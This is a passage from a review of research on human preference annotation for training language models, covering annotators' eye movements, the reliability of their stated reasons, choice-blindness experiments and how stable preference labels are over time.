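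Gaze at the end of a trial is especially hard to interpret because people need time to report a choice after making it. Someone who has decided on the left option usually looks at it before pressing the key. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice*, a 2026 reanalysis of the snack data, shows that this delay can produce both the gaze cascade and the tendency to choose the last item looked at, even if gaze has no influence on the decision.

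The reanalysis also tested two predictions of the attentional model, and neither held. The first was that the last look would matter more when people like both snacks, as in the example with ratings of 5 and 2. The second was that people would look especially long at the chosen snack when they had rated it lower than the other, because it would need a larger boost from gaze to be chosen. This second prediction failed in the original data and in six similar datasets. Gaze also kept shifting towards the chosen snack after the key press, when it could no longer affect the choice.

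But a model in which gaze shifts only after the decision doesn't fit all the data. When people looked at one snack and then the other, a longer first look still made them more likely to choose the first snack, although they had probably not decided yet. According to the reanalysis, gaze reflects processes both during and after the decision. Brain imaging also supports some role for gaze during the decision. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* found that looking more at an option went with stronger signals of its accumulated value.

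If gaze influences choices, an interface that draws annotators' eyes to one response will bias the labels. If gaze only follows the decision, the last second of a gaze recording mostly duplicates the label and is little help in explaining how the annotator reached it.

### Pictures shown side by side

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, tested whether gaze predicts choice in a task much like preference annotation. Thirty people each saw 60 text prompts, each with two AI-generated images, and chose the image they preferred. They took 11 seconds per choice on average. They divided their gaze evenly between the images until about a second before the key press, and by the key press they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time.

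The image a person looked at last was alone enough to predict the choice in 76% of trials, and adding all the other gaze measures didn't improve the prediction. Without it, the other measures predicted 68% of choices, which the researchers took as a sign that gaze is biased towards the chosen image throughout the trial.

That conclusion is doubtful because the looking times and counts still include the final second. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds in total and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the chosen image's share of gaze rises steadily from 50% to 80% in the last second, it averages 65%, against 35% for the other image, which gives the chosen image a lead of up to 0.3 seconds. So the whole difference could arise in the final second. Recalculating the totals without that second would show whether people were already looking longer at the image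 they went on to choose.

How often people switched their gaze between the images was more informative about their confidence. They switched 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. The number of switches distinguished confident choices from the rest in 66% of trials, compared with 58% for response time. This fits the PreferRead finding that annotators who looped between responses disagreed slightly more often.

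### Responses read one after the other

In the OASST-ETC study, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded 24 people reading responses to 360 prompts from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with volunteers' ratings. They picked the two most contrasting responses to each prompt. Each participant judged 30 prompts, skipping any they felt unqualified to judge. Participants read and rated each response in turn, then chose between the two.

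Readers spent more time per word on the rejected responses (d = 0.20, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences). If the differences are normally distributed, readers spent longer per word on the rejected response in about 58% of pairs, too few to predict individual labels well.

In this analysis, "rejected" means that the response was labeled as rejected in the original dataset, not necessarily that the reader rejected it. The researchers kept the dataset's labels because developers would train on them. The result therefore shows how 24 people read responses that other people had rated lower. The difference was slightly larger (d = 0.26) for the 107 pairs on which all three readers chose the same response, but the labels still came from the dataset.

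The texts themselves may explain part of the difference. The researchers also used a program that predicts reading times from the text alone. It predicted a difference in the same direction for total reading time (d = 0.12), and for first fixations it predicted a larger difference than the real one (0.22 compared with 0.18). Something about the wording of the rejected responses seems to make them slower to read, whatever the reader thinks of them.

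The chosen responses had longer words on average, which should have slowed readers down, so word length can't explain the faster reading. But the chosen responses were also longer overall, and people tend to speed up as they get further into a text. That alone could lower the average time per word for a longer response. Comparing only the first 30 words of each response would remove this effect.

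### Which score the GREAT study predicted

The GREAT study had far more readers per text. Thirty-eight students each read 15 pairs from a pool of 39 texts and rated their preference on a five-point scale. The paper describes these ratings as its main outcome, but its main regressions predict the scores from MT-Bench, a public dataset in which other people had already compared the texts. The two sets of ratings matched in 80% of cases.

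| Gaze measure | Prediction | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per pixel | Faster reading goes with a higher score | +0.885 | Opposite |
| Backward eye movements | More of them go with a higher score | +0.015 | As predicted |
| Total fixation time | More time goes with a lower score | −0.519 | As predicted |

He and colleagues say that the first result supports their hypothesis, but it is the opposite of what they predicted. They expected people to read better texts faster, then interpreted the slower reading as deeper engagement. They also interpreted shorter total fixation time as a sign that better texts are easier to process. These two explanations are in tension, but the results don't strictly contradict each other, because a short text that people read slowly has a long time per pixel and a short total time.

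The p-values, some as low as one in a billion, also make the evidence look stronger than it is. About 17 people read each text, and the regressions count each reading separately even though the MT-Bench score didn't come from these readers. With only 39 texts, a few unusual ones could produce much of the pattern. The three gaze measures together explained 9.9% of the variation in scores. Word surprise, as measured by a language model, explained 6.2% on its own, and all of these measures together explained 11.9%.

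A second analysis did predict the readers' own preferences. For pairs with a strong preference, a reward model using the text alone was right 60.1% of the time, and adding the best combination of gaze measures raised this to 63.9% (p = 0.046). These pairs made up about 30% of the data, or about 146, so the improvement amounts to five or six more correct predictions. When the researchers trained on all pairs, including weak preferences and ties, gaze raised overall accuracy from 50.5% to at most 51.7%.

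### Gaze and mouse movements during chats

IFLLM is closer to ordinary chatbot use because the workers asked their own questions, on topics such as public figures, and stated their own preferences. In 695 of the comparisons, they saw two responses side by side.

Chang and colleagues found that the layout affected where people looked. People focused on the opening words of the right-hand response. On the left-hand response, they focused near the end of the first line and the start of the next ones, and they read faster. They soon reached the end of short responses and reread parts of them. With long responses, they stayed near the beginning for longer and moved on slowly.

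The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict each worker's choice using measurements of gaze and mouse movements. It was right 64% of the time, compared with about 55% for reward models that used only the text. The reward models did barely better than chance, probably because all the responses came from capable models and the workers knew little about the topics. Workers tended to prefer the response they had spent more time on and read further into.

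The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers selected their measurements using the workers' choices in the same comparisons they later tested on. They started with more than 100 measurements, trained a random forest on all the data and kept the 50 it relied on most. They then ran the usual cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the comparisons after training on the other four. A measurement that matched the workers' choices only by chance was therefore more likely to be kept, and the same chance match would raise the accuracy in the test.

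Without this selection, the random forest was right 60.7% of the time, which is the safer estimate and still about five points above the text-only models. Dropping useless measurements can also genuinely improve accuracy, so the selected version's true accuracy may lie between the two figures. Choosing the 50 measurements separately within each training set would settle this.

Mouse movement toward the answer button may also reveal the choice. Workers entered their preferences directly below the responses, and the website kept recording while they did so. The "reviewing" measurements leave out an estimate of this period, but the "total" ones include it. The program only used positions inside the response boxes, so it had no data on the click itself, but a worker moving to answer may have crossed one of the boxes or glanced back at the preferred response. Of the measurements that tracked position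 over time, mainly those from the beginning and end of the recording were selected. Without data from the last few seconds before an answer, the program would have to predict choices from reading alone.

### Training on predicted preferences

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored each model's answers from 1 to 10. The gain is the average difference between these scores and the same model's scores before this training.

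| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' actual choices | | 0.11 |
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Selected measurements without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Selected measurements without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| All selected measurements | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Of the paper's two main results, the highest accuracy came from a version of the program that used gaze, and the largest training gain came from a version that did not. Chang and colleagues suspect that the version with gaze picked up webcam noise, which particularly harmed the models' longer answers. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the mouse-based version's advantage over text alone is unlikely to be due to chance.

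Guesses about what the workers preferred improved the models more than the workers' actual choices did. This may be partly because the training method gave more weight to confident guesses. The workers' choices had no confidence measure, so the researchers had to train on them differently. The gains also depend on how GPT-4.1 mini judges answers. They show that mouse data can produce useful training preferences, but are weak evidence that mouse movements reveal what a particular worker wanted.

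### Reward models with synthetic gaze

Some reward models use predictions of gaze instead of recordings of annotators. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) used existing programs to predict how long people would look at each word of a text, then fed these predictions into a reward model together with the text. The best versions were 4 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the same reward models without the predictions. On the OpenAssistant data, for example, accuracy with one base model rose from 65.5% to 71.5%.

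These predictions can't contain anything about how an annotator read the response, because the program calculates them from the words the reward model already has. They may still help by pointing the reward model to properties of the text, such as rare or unexpected words, that it would otherwise need more data to learn. Some of the gain could also come from the additional network that processes the gaze data, and replacing the predictions with random numbers would show how much.

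Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, combined real and synthetic gaze data. They added a term to direct preference optimization that compares a model's internal representation of a sentence with one derived from readers' eye movements. This made the models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Bad grammar disrupts reading, but this result doesn't show whether eye movements also indicate which of two fluent answers readers find more helpful.

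### Why the studies point in different directions

The studies of recorded gaze differ in what they measured, whose preferences they used and how they displayed the options:

| Study | Measure | Whose preference | Display | More time on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajbich and colleagues | Total time | Viewer's own | Side by side | Chosen snack |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Total time | Viewer's own | Side by side | Chosen image |
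| Chang and colleagues | Total time | Reader's own | Side by side | Preferred response |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | Time per word | Original dataset's | One after the other | Rejected response |
| He and colleagues | Time per pixel | MT-Bench's | One after the other | Higher-scored text |
| He and colleagues | Total fixation time | MT-Bench's | One after the other | Lower-scored text |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing total time with time per word. Suppose someone reads a chosen response of 70 words at 0.50 seconds per word and a rejected one of 50 words at 0.55 seconds per word. They spend 35 seconds on the chosen response and 27.5 on the rejected one, even though they spend less time on each word of the chosen response. The chosen responses in OASST-ETC were longer, so readers may well have spent more time on them in total.

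Using other people's labels instead of the reader's own choices makes a link between gaze and preference look weaker. If a reader's choice matches the dataset's label 80% of the time, as in the GREAT study, the difference in looking time keeps its sign in 80% of pairs and flips in 20%, so on average 60% of it remains. At the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues reported for Anthropic's data, 26% would remain. The mismatch can hide a real effect, but it can reverse one only if readers disagree with the labels more often than they agree, or look differently at the pairs where they disagree.

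What looking time measures depends on whether the two responses are shown together or one after the other. With both on screen, a person divides attention between them, can go back to the favourite and looks at it again when answering. Someone reading the first of two responses in sequence has nothing to compare it with yet, so time per word depends mostly on how hard the text is and how carefully the person reads. The gaze cascade can't occur while only one response is visible.

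A better test would show text responses side by side, use the annotators' own choices and leave out the last few seconds of viewing. It would also separate the first reading from later returns, because annotators go back more often to the response they choose. To find out whether looking affects the choice, researchers could keep a randomly chosen response on the screen for longer, as has been done with faces. Longer viewing might make that response more appealing, but it would also give annotators more time to find its mistakes.

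## Whether annotators' stated reasons explain their choices

Eye movements and response times don't show why an annotator preferred a response. The simplest way to investigate this is to ask the annotator, who can nearly always give a reason, called a rationale. Rationales help find mistakes and misunderstandings, but they are weak evidence of what made the annotator choose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed people the response they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen, and asked why they had picked it. Most wrote a justification without objecting.

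### Four ways to ask

| Method | What the annotator does | When |
|---|---|---|
| List | Ticks reasons on a prepared list | Before or after the choice |
| Free text | Writes a phrase or a few sentences | Usually with the choice or just after it |
| Span highlights | Marks good or bad stretches of a response | While reading, often before the choice |
| Thinking aloud | Says whatever comes to mind | During reading and choosing |

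Annotators often give their reasons in free text. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared long research reports written by AI and gave the main reason for each choice in one to three sentences. The developers trained on the choices alone and used the reasons only for auditing and quality control. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators made six choices about each pair of short stories and could add a written reason. Making reasons optional saves time, but the reasons annotators do write probably come mostly from pairs that are easy to explain.

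*Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that most datasets lack reasons because of the cost, because interfaces have no place for them, and because it is difficult to motivate annotators to write good ones. It also points out that nobody has a record of the annotator's actual thinking to check a stated reason against.

An annotator who is asked for a reason after choosing can invent one to fit the choice. Asking beforehand avoids this but can change the choice. Someone who has to mark factual errors before choosing will look for them, and may reject a response they would otherwise have chosen.

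### Highlighting before choosing

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, from December 2025, combined three of the four methods. In a pilot, three annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 100 responses and explained each highlight in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into a list of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The list includes "It states a useful fact", "It's too wordy" and "I just disagree with it".

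Four new annotators then judged pairs of long answers that a small language model had written from a source document, such as a restaurant review or a news article. They highlighted passages in both answers and ticked reasons for each highlight before choosing the better answer and writing down why. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer but only 0.5 liked ones, and ticked 3.8 reasons for each.

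The four annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. The researchers don't regard the differences in passages and reasons as real disagreement, because the instructions didn't ask annotators to mark everything good or bad. An annotator might leave out a flaw that another marked and still accept it as a flaw if asked. This explanation is plausible, and showing annotators each other's highlights would test it. But if two people reject the same answer and mark different flaws, the highlights don't show which flaw mattered to either of them.

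The highlights were also long, averaging about 79 words (about 115,000 words across 1,448 highlights). A highlight of that length covers a paragraph, but the annotator may have objected to only one word in it.

The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, only 36 seconds longer than just choosing an answer. That is very little time for about ten highlights and 40 ticked boxes, so annotators probably did much of this work in time they would otherwise have spent rereading and weighing the answers. If so, highlighting replaced part of their usual way of deciding rather than just recording it. Comparing choices made with and without highlighting would show whether it also changes which answer they choose.

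### Written explanations for side-by-side choices

*Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a second dataset from 2025, in which 15 native English speakers compared 1,242 pairs of responses to 125 prompts. For each pair, the annotators judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately, and explained each judgement in writing. They could pick either response or call both good or both bad. Each annotator made 87 comparisons on average, so most pairs had only one annotator. The dataset therefore can't show whether two people who make the same choice also give the same reason.

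The researchers used the data for a competition in which AI systems had to predict the judgements and explanations. The winning system got 57% of the judgements right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four options. OpenAI's GPT-4o was used to score the explanations, and it rated 33% of the winning system's as matching the annotator's. A system that predicts judgements better does not necessarily predict explanations better. The runner-up got more judgements right than the organisers' simple baseline (39% compared with 30%) but matched fewer explanations (18% compared with 24%).

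The competition treated the annotators' explanations as the correct answers. But annotators may not know what caused their choices, so an AI system that gives a different explanation isn't necessarily wrong about the cause.

### Causes people do not report

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people can accurately explain their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson claimed in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their view, people explain a choice by reporting a plausible cause for it, and the explanation is correct if that happens to be the real cause.

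In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it. Broukhim and colleagues' participants, who favoured whichever response came second, might also have denied that the order influenced them.

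People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The two groups gave the scene almost the same rating for emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passage predicted much the same effect, so those who had read it seem to have relied on the same assumptions about literature.

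A third study is relevant to datasets like that of Mikhailov and colleagues, where annotators are supposed to judge each criterion independently. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent as more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that disliking these traits had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact their low opinion of him had made them dislike the traits. An annotator who dislikes a response's tone might likewise judge the response less truthful and then give that as the reason for rejecting it.

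Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls their review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter expected. It also argues that agreement between participants and outsiders is ambiguous, since someone who remembers the real cause and someone who guesses it correctly will give the same answer. That objection has less force in the experiment with the novel, where both groups were wrong.

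### When to trust a verbal report

In the main reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people can accurately report what they are paying attention to because it is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud requires little extra processing, at most putting an image or impression into words. But a motive may never have been in short-term memory, in which case the person has to infer it.

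On this view, many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed were bound to produce poor reports. The researchers often waited too long to ask, or asked about influences that people had never noticed. People could also answer some questions with a reasonable theory, which is easier than searching their memory.

Reports made during a task or immediately afterwards did much better. In one card-sorting experiment, people's reasons were consistent with where they had put the card in all but 2 of 1,962 trials. But someone sorting cards is usually testing a definite rule, such as "large shapes go on the left", and can state it. An annotator comparing two recipes may have no such rule. Consistency is also a low standard for preferences, because "it was more detailed" fits nearly every choice of a longer response, whether or not the detail influenced the annotator.

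The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and how they evaluate things. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people may guess when asked about their motives, and warned that even a good report can leave things out. An annotator who says that a response contained a wrong date had probably noticed the date, but may also have been influenced by the response's length without mentioning it. Developers will therefore probably learn more by asking "What did you notice while reading?" than "Why did you prefer this response?"

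### Thinking aloud

Thinking aloud is the method that follows most directly from Ericsson and Simon's theory, but nobody appears to have published a think-aloud study of preference annotation. The closest study, PreferRead by de Langis and colleagues, recorded how annotators read but not what they were thinking. Evidence about the method therefore has to come from other tasks.

*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision revealed more of the intermediate steps than people who described it afterwards. Analysing such recordings has traditionally taken so much work that most studies had only a handful of participants.

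In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to reduce this work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the steps the player had tried. Two human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to do this for 50 attempts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable attempts in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

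The researchers also checked whether thinking aloud changed how people solved the problems. People who thought aloud solved 49% of them, and a silent group given the same problems solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). Those who spoke took about 6% longer. Both groups found the same problems hard, which suggests that they reasoned in much the same way. A meta-analysis of 94 earlier studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

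This may not hold for annotators. The players saw only four numbers, while an annotator has to read several hundred words, and reading one sentence while talking about another is difficult. Some annotators might just read the responses aloud. Even in the number game, where the software prompted players to talk whenever they fell silent, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant. A study of annotators would need a silent group judging the same pairs, to see whether speaking changes which responses annotators choose.

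### Do highlights match what people look at?

Highlights and gaze both pick out words, so researchers can compare them directly. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, de Langis and Kang (2022) did this for politeness and sentiment, three years before PreferRead. Their 20 participants read 90 short texts in blocks of ten. The researchers announced a style for each block, such as "polite", but included two texts of a different style. They expected people to look longer at the words that signalled the unexpected style. The highlights came from an earlier dataset, in which three annotators per text marked the words that contributed to its style.

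Annotators typically highlighted stock phrases. In "Thank you for your kind comment", they marked only "thank you", while readers' eyes lingered on "your kind comment". Of the pieces of text identified by highlighting or gaze, 26% to 31% were identified by both, depending on the gaze measure.

This overlap is about what chance would produce, though De Langis and Kang describe it as partial. They counted a piece of text as important if its score was above the median. If each method picked half the pieces at random, a quarter would be in both selections and three quarters in at least one, for an overlap of 33%. If ties at the median reduced each selection to 40% of the pieces, the chance overlap would be 25%. The two methods' scores were also nearly uncorrelated.

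The highlights may still be accurate. "Thank you" makes the sentence polite, and it is so familiar that readers take it in at a glance. The highlights and the gaze data also came from different people doing different tasks, and neither group was choosing between responses. The comparison does suggest that gaze can't be used to check whether a highlight is honest, because a word can matter a great deal to a judgement even if the reader barely looks at it. Adding highlights to a task like PreferRead would at least allow researchers to compare the same annotator's highlights and gaze.

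### Justifying a choice one did not make

Wu tested stated reasons more directly, with a method called choice blindness. In the first experiment to use the method, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of two faces. The experimenters sometimes handed them the photograph they hadn't chosen and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps when they happened, and often justified a choice they hadn't made. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

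Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific. Each saw 20 pairs of responses from the Helpful-Harmless dataset, side by side below the conversation, and selected the one they thought was better in each pair. In half of the trials, a new page appeared 0.8 seconds after the choice. It showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the participant to justify the choice. In four of these trials per person, 200 in all, the page showed the response the participant had rejected.

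Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and all of the objections came from 11 of the 50 participants. In the other swapped trials, participants wrote a justification without saying that anything was wrong. These justifications were as long as those from ordinary trials and took about the same time to write, so a reviewer couldn't have identified them by length or writing time.

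One conversation was about why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response explaining that people had associated Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky, with the Devil. The next page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and "the sun". The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and cited the statement about brightness. That statement didn't appear in the response the participant had chosen, so it can't have been the reason for the choice.

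But this was not the usual outcome. Wu had language models classify all 200 justifications by the response they described, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the justification contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Details of the response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the response shown after the swap | 42 | 21.0% |
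| Nothing specific to either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant, for example, praised a response for going into more detail about what Columbus wanted. The response they had chosen did this, but the one on the screen didn't. Of the 111 justifications that mentioned specific details without objecting, 62% described the original choice. Wu interprets these justifications as a sign that people had implicitly detected the swap. A simpler explanation is that they remembered why they had chosen the response and wrote that down without rereading the page. In that case they missed the swap because they weren't looking, and their stated reason may have been genuine.

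The 42 justifications that describe the swapped response are the best evidence of invented reasons. The count depends on the classification, which is difficult when two responses cover the same material. Wu's reviewers reclassified 13 justifications in a second round. Applying the same procedure to ordinary trials would show how often it attributes a justification to the wrong response.

### What an unnoticed swap shows

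The 91% figure counts people who didn't object, some of whom may have noticed the swap. In a questionnaire after the task, nine of the 39 people who had never objected described the swap. They may have realised only when asked, or noticed earlier and blamed a software fault. Paid workers have little reason to delay a task by objecting. The classification also required an explicit statement that the displayed response was not the chosen one. Participants who only criticised the response weren't counted, though they may well have suspected something.

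The swap was hard to spot because the page showed only one response, without the alternative or an identifying letter, so participants had to remember which text they had picked. Wu notes that many annotation websites keep both responses on the screen. People might catch more swaps there. But the responses were no longer than 500 characters and the swap took less than a second, so participants had little time to forget.

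Many of the pairs may also have been hard to choose between. Participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Wu excluded pairs with nearly identical wording, but the rule required only that the texts differ by more than about 10%. Someone who saw little difference between two responses had little reason to object when they were swapped. If participants had rated the strength of each preference before the swap, Wu could have tested whether they noticed more swaps when their preferences were stronger.

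The swaps show that people monitor their choices poorly once they have made them. Wu concludes that developers partly construct the preferences used in training by the way they ask for them. That may be true, but the swaps don't establish it, because a person can choose a response for a good reason, forget the wording a second later and fail to notice a substitute. To find out whether the first choice was arbitrary, researchers would have to show the same person the same pair again, which Wu leaves to future work.

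The experiment undermines the use of a written justification as proof that the annotator chose carefully, since at least some people can write an equally convincing one for the opposite choice. The 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong, because the software swapped the responses only after recording the choice, and annotation software doesn't normally do this. Wu trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels to study the separate question of how much damage wrong labels would cause.

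### Uses that do not depend on introspection

A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. Suppose a developer asks which response is more accurate and an annotator writes, "This one is friendlier." The annotator may be wrong about what decided the choice, but evidently thinks friendliness is a good reason to call a response more accurate. The developer can then clarify the instructions or discard the label. This only works if the reasons are specific, and more than a third of the justifications in Wu's swapped trials were not specific.

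Stated reasons can also help a reviewer find errors. If an annotator highlights a sentence and ticks "It states something that's factually wrong", a reviewer can check the sentence, whether or not it influenced the choice. In the Lucifer example, a reviewer who compared the justification with the displayed text would see that the annotator had called a response accurate although it describes Lucifer as a planet.

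The largest measured benefit of annotators' reasons is in training. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, a language model used the annotator's reasons to rewrite the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite created a new preference pair, with the improved version as the chosen response and the previous version as the rejected one. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these pairs and another on the annotators' ordinary choices, and human judges compared the answers. The copy trained on rewrites had an Elo score of 1634 and the other had 1465, a gap that corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval for the gap from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81% of comparisons.

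The rewrites yielded 1,303 pairs and the ordinary choices only 277, but this difference explains little of the gain, because a copy trained on just 277 rewrites still scored 1620. But the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the reasons. The researchers leave open whether the model could have improved the passages just as well if annotators had highlighted them without saying what was wrong.

Reasons that no human gave can still help train AI judges. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, language models generated several lines of reasoning about a text, and the researchers kept one that ended in the same rating a human had given. Training AI judges on this reasoning brought their ratings closer to those of people. Nobody knew whether the human had reasoned that way, so better training results don't show that a rationale matches the annotator's actual reasoning.

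To test whether a stated reason is true, researchers have to change the thing it refers to, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the passage about the crib. Suppose many annotators say they preferred a response because of its numbered list. Researchers could show the response with the list to one random group and as plain paragraphs to another, each time against the same alternative. If the response wins equally often in both versions, the list made no difference to the group's choices, however many people cite it. Researchers could run the same test on features nobody mentions, such as position on the screen. This test is harder to run on an individual annotator, because someone who has judged one version may remember it when the other appears.

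## Whether labels are stable, and what unstable labels do to a reward model

People who overlook a swapped response might still make the same choice if they saw the pair again, but researchers rarely check this. In one small test, people preferred the same response in 68% of cases after three days. Random errors in the labels shrink the differences between a reward model's scores, but the better response still scores higher. If the errors consistently favour one kind of response, the worse response can score higher.

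### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues the answers were only weakly correlated, as if many people had answered at random. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to preference labels, explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Answers shift dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option, which labelers don't have when they must choose between two responses.

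The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). People often care about a choice but have no existing ranking of the options, so they form a preference from whatever comes to mind when asked. This is why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. An annotator choosing between an old vampire film and a new zombie film may think first of how recent the films are on one day and of vampires on another, and so choose differently.

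An annotator who picks response A 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on it. If the annotator has no real preference (a non-attitude), the label gives a reward model nothing useful to learn. Preferences that shift with something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses, are the most harmful because a reward model can learn the irrelevant feature.

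### How to test for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four tests, each of which compares two judgements by the same annotator:

| Test | What changes | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | Only the time | Non-attitude |
| Reworded item | The wording but not the meaning | Constructed preference |
| Reordered item | Which response comes first | Carelessness or a shortcut |
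| Related items | The item, but not the value at stake | No settled position |

The last column is only a rough guide, because a constructed preference can also change when an annotator sees the same item twice. Annotators who consistently misread the criterion can still pass every test.

For routine use, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator enough for a reliable estimate. But for choices between two responses, that is too few to judge an individual annotator. Someone who repeats 70% of their choices in the long run could easily score from 50% to 90% on 20 repeats. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to about 61% to 79%.

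### The same choice three days later

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot responses that draw on stored information about them. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier judgments.

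| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, and the gap between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Answering "about the same" also counted as a change, so fewer than 32% may have reversed their choice. But participants were judging answers to their own questions. Crowdworkers who judge answers to a stranger's question have less context and may be less consistent.

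A repeat rate can be turned into an error rate. Suppose that an annotator has a settled preference in every pair, but that each choice independently goes against it with probability e. The annotator gives the same answer twice by being right both times or wrong both times, so

repeat rate = (1 − e)² + e²

and a rate of 68% gives e = 0.2. As with agreement between annotators, though, the figure is ambiguous. It would also be 68% if annotators had firm preferences in 36% of pairs and tossed a coin in the other 64%.

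Other judgements are more stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but a perfect record still indicates stability. Different annotators agreed with each other much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity.

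*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also provides indirect evidence about stability over a longer period. It brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. They preferred a model trained on all participants' old ratings to a generic one, so some of the preferences in those ratings had lasted. Adapting the model to each person's own old ratings brought only a marginal further gain. Individual tastes may have changed, or each person may have given too few ratings to learn from.

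### Looking for repeats in existing data

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale:

| Dataset | What people rated | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Quality of chatbot responses | 683 | 136 (19.9%) |
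| PluriHarms | Harmfulness of prompts | 673 | 240 (35.7%) |

They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger count in an appendix, where 43,933 pairs qualified as similar and 54.9% of them were inconsistent. A pool that large probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which participants saw together and had good reason to rate differently.

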